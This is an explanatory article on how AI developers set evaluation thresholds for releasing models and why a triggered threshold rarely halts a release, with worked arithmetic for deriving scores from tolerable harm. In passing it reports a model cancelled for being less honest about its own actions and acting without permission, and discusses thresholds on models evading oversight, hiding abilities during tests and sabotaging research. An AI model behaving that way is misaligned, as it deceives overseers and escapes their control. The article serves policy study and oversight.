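# Evaluation thresholds for releasing AI models: how the minimum score is set and why it rarely stops a release

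## What is an evaluation threshold, and what decision does it control?

An evaluation threshold is a cutoff that an AI developer sets for its test results and ties to a decision about a model. After training a new model, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google tests what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. It then decides whether to offer the model to the public, and on what terms. The developer can go ahead as planned if the result falls on one side of the cutoff, but otherwise it must do something more first.

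Most large developers publish their thresholds for catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons, in a safety framework. This is a policy that links evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model of a given ability, including training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering and monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and guarding against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

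METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic issued the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. UK government guidance from that period described the same practice of setting thresholds in advance, committing to specific measures at each, and being prepared to pause if the measures are missing. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies.

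### Evaluations and scores

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, where the score is the share the model gets right. Other evaluations need people, such as red-teaming, in which experts may spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave. Volunteers may also attempt a task with and without the model's help to measure its uplift, the difference the model makes to their success.

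Developers combine these tests in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it adds no new biological danger.
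- A bottleneck assessment looks for a skill whose absence keeps most people from causing harm. If experts think that laboratory technique is what stops a novice from making a weapon, the developer tests whether the model can supply it.
- A threat simulation has people work through a harmless stand-in for a large part of the whole attack. Some have the model and some do not, and the testers compare how many succeed.

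A developer may start with the comparison that takes little work and move on only if it is inconclusive, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that the approaches often overlap in practice.

A benchmark score is a proxy for an ability, which is in turn a proxy for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines each capability threshold in words, for example as a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For its automated tests, OpenAI then chooses "indicative thresholds", scores that it treats as a sign that a model may fit the description. Deciding whether the model does fit still takes judgment, including about how far to trust the tests.

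### Lines that run in opposite directions

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at or above which a developer says it must take further action. A minimum safety score is the result a model must reach on a test of behaviour or safeguards before release. High scores are therefore a warning for the first and low scores for the second. Both can apply to a single release. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that when Google released the model, it said the red-team results had met its launch thresholds, but also that it could not rule out that the model had reached several capability thresholds.

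A model can pass one threshold and fail the other. Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 questions about rescuing failed virology experiments, and treats 60% correct as reaching the capability threshold. The developer also gives the model 1,000 requests for dangerous help, some of them disguised, and requires it to refuse at least 990.

| | Virology questions (60% or more is the warning) | Refusals (at least 99% required) |
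|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40%: under the capability threshold | 94.0%: fails the minimum |
| Model B | 75%: over the capability threshold | 99.6%: passes the minimum |

Model A answers sixty bad requests, but its virology answers are too weak to be much use to someone building a weapon. Its developer still needs to improve its refusals, because the same weakness may let through requests for help with fraud or abuse. Model B answers only four bad requests, but those answers could help someone build a weapon, so it may need a stricter minimum than 99% and other protections besides refusal. The safety minimum should therefore depend partly on the capability result, and combining the two results into one "safety score" would hide the difference between the models.

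The two lines also require testing different versions of the model. If Model B refused to answer the virology questions, it would score near zero on them even if its ability were unchanged. OpenAI therefore runs capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, using its most powerful settings and the best supporting software available. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods. To test safeguards, testers attack the protected system that customers will use. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the protected model instead, but dropped that approach in 2025 because it considered it flawed.

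Half-hearted testing makes a model look readier for release than it is, on both the capability and refusal thresholds. If testers do too little to draw out the model's capabilities, its capability score will be too low, and weak attacks will make its refusal score too high.

Tests are inexact and safeguards take time to build, so a developer may add an alert threshold, which is set below a capability threshold and triggers closer testing. Google DeepMind (2025) builds its process on early-warning evaluations and applies some protections before a model reaches what it calls a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI's indicative thresholds work similarly, as a score above one can lead to deeper investigation before anyone concludes that the model is dangerous.

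A risk threshold differs from all of these because it limits harm itself, stated as a probability and a size. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. An AI counterpart might cap the yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack killing a thousand people. Such a limit is much closer to what the public cares about than a benchmark score, but the risk is harder to estimate than in aviation, because AI developers have few records of failure and general-purpose models can cause harm in many ways. Some experts at the meeting the OECD page describes were not persuaded by the objection that AI is new, since the nuclear industry was also new when people there began to discuss thresholds.

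The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability thresholds as a compromise for now, because they are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than the amount of computation used in training. But they leave the acceptable level of risk undefined. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but doesn't say what probability would be low enough, so the people deciding on a release have to judge that themselves.

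### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI set out its procedure in unusual detail in April 2025. Simplified a little, it runs as follows.

1. Staff run the automated tests on every new model that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not already covered by existing safeguards, and compare the scores with the indicative thresholds.
2. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders.
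3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or tests by an outside organisation.
4. For a model over the line, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different terms of release.
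5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the go or no-go decision and accepts whatever risk is left. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI sets the minimum safety score at the fourth step, as an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard it relies on. The release decision comes at the fifth step. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice. The group also undertakes to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. A bad score therefore changes nothing until several people are persuaded to act on it, and no score stops a release by itself. This may be sensible, given how rough the proxies are.

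OpenAI has since extended the reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company also wants to work towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Anthropic ties its main assessment less closely to individual launches. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release.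 They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after approving the report.

Both bodies must explicitly approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists, including from rivals' models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can report that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed.

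### A trigger is not a halt

A trigger is a finding that a model has reached a threshold, or may have reached it, which brings a stated duty into force. Proof of a crossing is not always necessary. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra, and that doubt was enough to call for a response. Depending on the framework and the finding, a trigger may lead to:

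- more testing, to find out whether the model has really crossed the line;
- stronger safeguards, such as better filters, closer monitoring or tighter security;
- narrower access, for instance release only to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked;
- delay, until the safeguards are ready;
- cancellation of the release.

A release counts as halted only if the developer delays it, cancels it or withholds the model entirely. For the most serious thresholds, a halt can also apply to training or internal use. Restricted access is a borderline case, because the developer releases the model but withholds it from most people.

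Some published policies include capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment, but not both. METR found each in nine of the twelve policies, though not in the same nine. Magic, a maker of coding models, had only the thresholds, and the South Korean company Naver had only the halting conditions.

Two decisions at OpenAI in September 2026 show that a model can meet a threshold for dangerous capability and still be released, while poor behaviour can stop a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels, and the model went on sale with stronger safeguards. Within a month of that launch, OpenAI cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI did so because of poor results on tests of behaviour, in which the model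 was less honest about its own actions and pressed ahead without permission.

A threshold can be triggered without stopping a release, so the two have to be checked separately. The number of findings that a model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold shows how often thresholds are triggered. Determining how often they stop a release requires looking at what developers did after those findings.

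In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, it largely explains why no release had been halted under its framework. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the release date alone doesn't show whether it was released because its safeguards were good enough, because the developer moved the threshold, or because the developer accepted more risk than it had planned to.

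A threshold can affect a model even when the release stays on schedule. OpenAI has committed to starting work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. If that work is finished in time, the threshold will have changed the product without delaying the release.

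## What do developers' published thresholds say?

Most published thresholds describe a dangerous ability in a sentence or two, without naming a test or a passing score. The largest developers worry about roughly the same things, mainly biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. But they set their thresholds at different levels and differ in what they require when a model reaches one.

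The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices in late September. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated April 17. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft also have frameworks. The wording given here for those four comes from their 2025 versions, which they may have revised since.

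OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI has two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical level creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can help novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a threat without human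 intervention.

Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones, but is more specific about who would use the model. Its threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model meets the threshold if it lets that team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Google has one Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. It also has a lower threshold for these weapons, called a Tracked Capability Level. Google added this type of threshold in April 2026 for harm that is "significant but not severe".

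| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical (first route) | An expert | Not stated | A new threat on the level of the most dangerous agents listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
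| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | An event at least as bad as COVID-19 |
| Google, Critical Capability Level | Groups with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

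The third column matters because if a developer compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold. Comparing every model with a fixed point in the past prevents this. But the three companies chose different points, and Anthropic's comparison for new weapons already includes the help that a 2023 chatbot could give.

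Because of these differences, the thresholds can't be placed on a single scale. For example, a model might greatly help trained chemists on a modest budget make a known weapon, but be too technical for a novice to follow. It would not reach OpenAI's High level, which is about novices, or either of Anthropic's thresholds. It might still reach Google's, which depends on the group's resources and not its training.

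Amazon's 2025 framework is closest to OpenAI's High level. A model met its threshold if it could guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one of these weapons, with help well beyond what other public tools offer. That is arguably a higher bar than OpenAI's, because using a weapon successfully is a separate problem from making one.

OpenAI's two documents give some reason to doubt that these thresholds were calculated from an amount of harm. The Frontier Governance Framework sets its limit at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, far below the thousands of dead or gravely injured in the Preparedness Framework. Yet it defines its middle tier for biology and chemistry in almost exactly the words the Preparedness Framework uses for High. If OpenAI had worked backwards from harm, the much smaller amount should have led to a lower capability threshold.

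### Hacking

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. For the Critical level, a model must be able to do one of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and build working attacks on them, without human help;
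- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", or how well defended a "hardened" system must be. It had to judge both in practice for Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level. OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI also used automated benchmarks, but it based its conclusion on all the evidence and didn't name a score that decided the classification.

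OpenAI took the more cautious reading and treated the threshold as met, although a sceptic could say that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI could have reached the opposite decision under the same wording.

Google's cybersecurity threshold is even looser. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. This definition is nearly circular, so whether a model reaches the threshold depends mostly on the unpublished scenarios that Google uses to judge the help.

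Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for hacking, so a model could reach OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

In its 2025 framework, Meta first listed catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in to a large company's network protected by best security practice. It then described scenarios that could lead to each outcome and asked how much a model would contribute. A model was at the High level if it gave significant help towards a scenario without making it possible. It was at the Critical level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out the scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk for the planned release.

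Starting from outcomes keeps attention on harm better than listing skills does. But "uniquely" is a demanding condition, because a model that makes a catastrophe possible wouldn't meet it if another tool could also make that catastrophe possible.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The thresholds for AI research are the easiest to compare, because two of the three large developers define them with numbers. Faster AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner and leave less time to prepare safeguards.

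| Threshold | Speed-up that counts | Compared with | Must it have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of models in one-fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Yes, and for several months |
| Anthropic, automated research | Twice the rate of progress | Both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen, without significant AI help | No, expecting it is enough |
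| Google, acceleration level 1 | "Substantially" faster progress | Historical rates | Yes |

OpenAI gives the example of completing a step like the one from o1 to its successor o3 in four weeks, which implies that such a step would take about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If AI tools cut it to ten weeks, that could meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's. Google's staff would have to decide whether twice as fast is "substantially" faster.

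Each company also has a second route to its line, based on replacing researchers.

- For OpenAI, it is a research agent of superhuman ability.
- For Anthropic, it is a set of models that could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost.
- Google puts this in a separate and higher threshold, for a model that can do all the work of any team improving its AI, at roughly the same cost as the people.

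A system that replaced everyone at three times the cost would therefore cross Anthropic's line but probably not Google's.

OpenAI has a lower threshold here as well. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI doesn't say how to measure that.

Anthropic explains its number with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, the computing power used to train a model triples and better methods make that computing power three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is easier, since it doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

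The speed-up must also plausibly come largely from automation, not from hiring or buying more chips. In July 2026 Anthropic added that AI doesn't cross the line if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. AI could therefore do most of the company's research without crossing this threshold's speed-up line, as long as overall progress stayed at its old pace. Anthropic defines the speed-up this way because it wants to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, but it admits that this has been difficult to turn into something it can measure.

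The words "observe or expect" mattered in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a financial filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the system card is about a single model. Testing the latest model is not enough to check whether a company has met a threshold of this kind.

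### Misalignment and manipulation

Developers have done less to define thresholds for models that act against their makers' wishes. A model reaches Google's threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" if it can learn about its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. OpenAI lists related abilities, such as a model hiding what it can do during a test, as research topics without High or Critical levels. Its legal framework has three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of this part exploratory.

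Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use the model. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects models working inside AI companies to meet the threshold first, since they could interfere with the training of later models there. A model could therefore meet the threshold when it works in the company's own research team but not when it handles customer-service chats.

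For large-scale manipulation, Google has an exploratory Critical Capability Level and OpenAI has no tiers yet. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

### What a developer must do, and who decides

A threshold that sounds strict may require little of the developer. If an OpenAI model reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity, the company must have strong security controls, and it must add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model publicly. For cybersecurity, it must also guard against misalignment before using the model widely inside the company. If a model reaches the High level in AI self-improvement, OpenAI needs only the security controls.

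OpenAI's text is strictest at the Critical level. In all three areas, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The published framework describes the High standard over several pages but contains no Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached it while the 2025 version was still the published one, so outsiders had no public standard to compare the model's safeguards against. In its *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections.

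Anthropic divides its duties into what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as those it already has, including filters that screen for dangerous conversations. Once AI research accelerates enough, it plans to do the following:

- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search them for problems;
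- systematically assess how its models behave;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish Risk Reports on all this that at least one outside expert reviews.

The recommendations for the industry go further. At the same threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even a user backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with the developer's models. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to delay in certain situations that depend on its competitors, but crossing a threshold doesn't by itself oblige it to halt.

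Anthropic's AI research threshold of twice the normal pace is easier to reach than OpenAI's of five times, but crossing OpenAI's requires a halt, while crossing Anthropic's mostly requires work and disclosure. A company may find it easier to admit that it has crossed a threshold if it doesn't have to stop much as a result.

Google must show that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. Its staff assess the safeguards and write a safety case. For misuse risks such as weapons and hacking, the rules on how people may use the model apply only to external release, so Google can keep developing the model and using it internally. For AI research, the rules also cover risky internal uses. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research institute RAND, but can accept a lower level it judges adequate.

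Google uses alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates and prepares a response. If it finds the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the threshold. This is reasonable if the first setting was too sensitive, but Google doesn't publish the settings, so outsiders can't see how often it moves them.

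The companies also differ in how clearly they say who decides. OpenAI and Anthropic name their chief executives, but Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Microsoft's 2025 framework gave the final decision to executives in charge of AI governance, or people they chose. Microsoft rated each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical, and a model rated high or critical needed safeguards that lowered the risk to medium before release. Amazon sent its results to senior leaders and promised not to release a model over its thresholds without suitable safeguards. Meta's senior decision-makers were to withhold a model at the company's High level until the risk had been reduced, and stop developing one at the Critical level.

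### The few passing scores

The numbers in most frameworks help to define a danger. OpenAI's one-fifth and Anthropic's doubling describe a pace of research, and the figure of 50 deaths describes a size of harm. None of them is a test result that a model must achieve before release. xAI's framework of August 2025 was unusual in including two required test results.

The first was an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. This is a minimum safety score that a company can check before every launch. How much a pass shows depends on how the test requests are worded, since a model may easily refuse blunt requests and still answer someone who disguises the question. The limit is also looser than it may appear. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting at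 least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again.

A limit such as xAI's 1 in 20 means little without the test it was set for. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The remaining 8.5% is above xAI's limit, but that doesn't necessarily make Astra less safe than a model that passed xAI's test, because the requests were deliberate attacks and OpenAI has other protections behind the model's own refusals. OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate it would have considered too low.

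xAI's second number was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK first establishes what a model appears to believe, and then puts it under pressure to say something else. A model that contradicts its own beliefs in 49% of cases would pass. The result does give some idea of how readily a model lies when pushed, which few other frameworks try to measure. But it doesn't show whether the model would deceive people over a long task or hide its abilities from testers, and xAI did not explain why lying just under half the time should be acceptable. As a condition for release, it is weak.

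*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that hardly any of the twelve companies it assessed had put a number on the risk they would tolerate, or specified a level of capability at which they would pause development. The paper scored the companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. These covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%.

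The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. The scores also predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's documents, though those versions are also vague about acceptable risk and when to pause.

### Why the test and the passing score are usually missing

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model could work alone. The company later replaced them with tasks it thought were better, and then had to list the change as a possible violation of its own rules, according to its record of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it stopped specifying evaluations in advance, arguing that fixed tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Version 3.4 of the policy still doesn't specify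 the tests.

Events since then support part of this argument. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. The test can't measure ability beyond a perfect score. OpenAI was also worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. A framework that named the original test in 2025 would have been out of date within about a year.

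OpenAI also notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove that it has. A model that fails simple questions about virology is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon, but one that answers them all may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Developers therefore want to weigh several kinds of evidence, as OpenAI did with Astra.

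A company could still publish its passing scores. OpenAI already sets its indicative thresholds before testing. It could publish each one with the name of the test, withhold any dangerous questions, and replace the threshold when the test is no longer useful. Unless a company publishes its thresholds, readers have to trust that it set them before seeing the results.

The same problem affects safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI lists ways of testing each safeguard, such as offering rewards for finding a way past it or measuring the time taken to fix a known weakness, but doesn't specify what result would count as failing.

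System cards and similar reports fill some of the gap. For each major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked area and the reasons for its decision. The Astra announcement named the tests the company used and gave results that readers could compare with those of its previous model, but it did not include the result that would have kept Astra under the Critical level.

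Anthropic's Risk Reports fill the gap with an argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Outsiders can check each claim for weaknesses, which is more than a score alone would allow. But "unlikely" and "low" have no fixed limits, so two careful readers could accept the same evidence and disagree about whether the model should have been released.

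## How can a minimum score be derived from an acceptable level of harm?

Most developers start by describing a dangerous ability, and few say how much harm they would tolerate from it. It is possible to work in the other direction, from an amount of harm to a test score. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in the paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies use risk thresholds in this way to help set their capability thresholds. Taken as far as a score, the derivation has four steps:

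1. Choose how much harm is tolerable.
2. Describe how a model could contribute to that harm.
3. Work out how much ability would push the harm past the limit.
4. Find the test score that marks this much ability.

### Choosing the tolerable harm

A developer should set the limit on acceptable harm before it sees its model's results, because afterwards it can pick a limit that the model meets. Standard risk management follows the same order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone estimates the risk.

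The limit on acceptable harm depends on how people weigh losses against benefits, so no formula can determine it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how far 166 experts agreed in 2024 with statements about thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts gave mild and nearly equal support to three ways of justifying a limit on risk: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43).

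Whoever chooses the limit on harm must also choose how to express it. An average of $5 million in damage a year could come from many small frauds, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $5 billion disaster. Both have the same expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Many people would tolerate the frauds but not the chance of disaster, so a limit on expected harm may need a second limit on the chance of very large losses.

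### From tolerable harm to a permitted rise in success

A risk model describes how the harm would come about, including who would attack, what they would have to do and how much damage a successful attack would cause. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a limited number of defined scenarios, because modelling every possible risk is extremely difficult. However, any harm outside those scenarios then counts as zero.

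Here is an invented example with a single scenario. Criminals try to shut down hospital networks 100 times a year, and each success does $50 million of damage. If a new AI model changes only their chance of success, then:

added yearly harm = attempts × rise in success probability × damage per success

Suppose the tolerable amount is $5 million a year. If all 100 attempts succeeded, the damage would be $5 billion, a thousand times that amount. The model may therefore raise the chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.2% to 0.3%, which would mean one extra successful attack every ten years.

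AI can also affect the other parts of the formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of uplift: attacks may succeed more often, attackers may launch more of them, or attackers may become able to attack larger and better-defended victims. In the hospital example, a model that left the success rate at 0.2% but prompted 50 more attempts a year would use up the whole $5 million.

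### From the permitted rise to a test score

According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a skill is dangerous to the extent that it brings a particular actor closer to a specified harm. Someone therefore has to work out how benchmark scores relate to success in attacks.

An uplift study using a harmless version of the attack would be the most direct method, but a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% is far too small to measure this way. The study would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

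Researchers can get round this by dividing the attack into stages. Suppose that criminals get into a hospital's network in 20% of attempts, and that 1% of those who get in complete the attack. The overall success rate is then 0.2%. If a model raises the first figure to 30%, the overall rate rises to 0.3%, the highest rate permitted. A study with about 300 people in each group could detect that ten-point rise in the first stage. The developer could repeat the study with several models, give each one an automated test, and set the cutoff at the test score where the ten-point rise appears.

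This still relies on the 1% figure for the rest of the attack, which the study didn't measure. If the true figure is 3%, the same model adds 0.3 points, three times the permitted amount, so the cutoff should have been lower.

Where nobody has run a study, experts can estimate the missing numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts how a model with a given benchmark score would change each part of the formula. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, and a computer then draws many combinations from those ranges to show how widely the total harm could vary. This produces statements such as "above this score, we are 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". In similar work on biology, which Murray and colleagues also describe, Righetti and Halstead ask how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone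 attacker would become if AI enabled ten percentage points more science undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

Few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack well, so Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts this work among the few publications the field has to build on.

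The same arithmetic gives a minimum safety score. Suppose the hospital attackers' chance of success would rise by 2 percentage points if they had the model without safeguards. To keep the rise to 0.1 points, the safeguards must remove 95% of the model's help. A 95% refusal rate may not achieve this, since attackers can keep trying. To learn which refusal rate is high enough, the developer would have to test people trying to get around the safeguards.

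### The method applied to hacking and biology

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an expected-harm formula of this kind to look for minimum thresholds that all developers could share. For hacking, it divides cybercrime into ten types, from phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure, and estimates how much harm AI would add to each.

One of the ten is ransomware against large companies. Anterola and colleagues assume that there would be 50,000 attempts a year without AI, that each success causes $4 million of damage, and that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts. Mythos Preview completed every step of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs, so they assume that 60% of the added attempts would succeed. The added damage would then be 5,000 × 60% × $4 million, or $12 billion a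 year.

Across all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is publicly available online. The paper compares this with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. The authors acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure is for a single incident. The law also doesn't define $1 billion of damage a year as acceptable.

Anterola and colleagues present their inputs as illustrations. They chose the figures for the ten types so that the harm without AI would add up to an external estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. But the total would still exceed $1 billion even at the bottom of the interval, or if better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes such as phishing.

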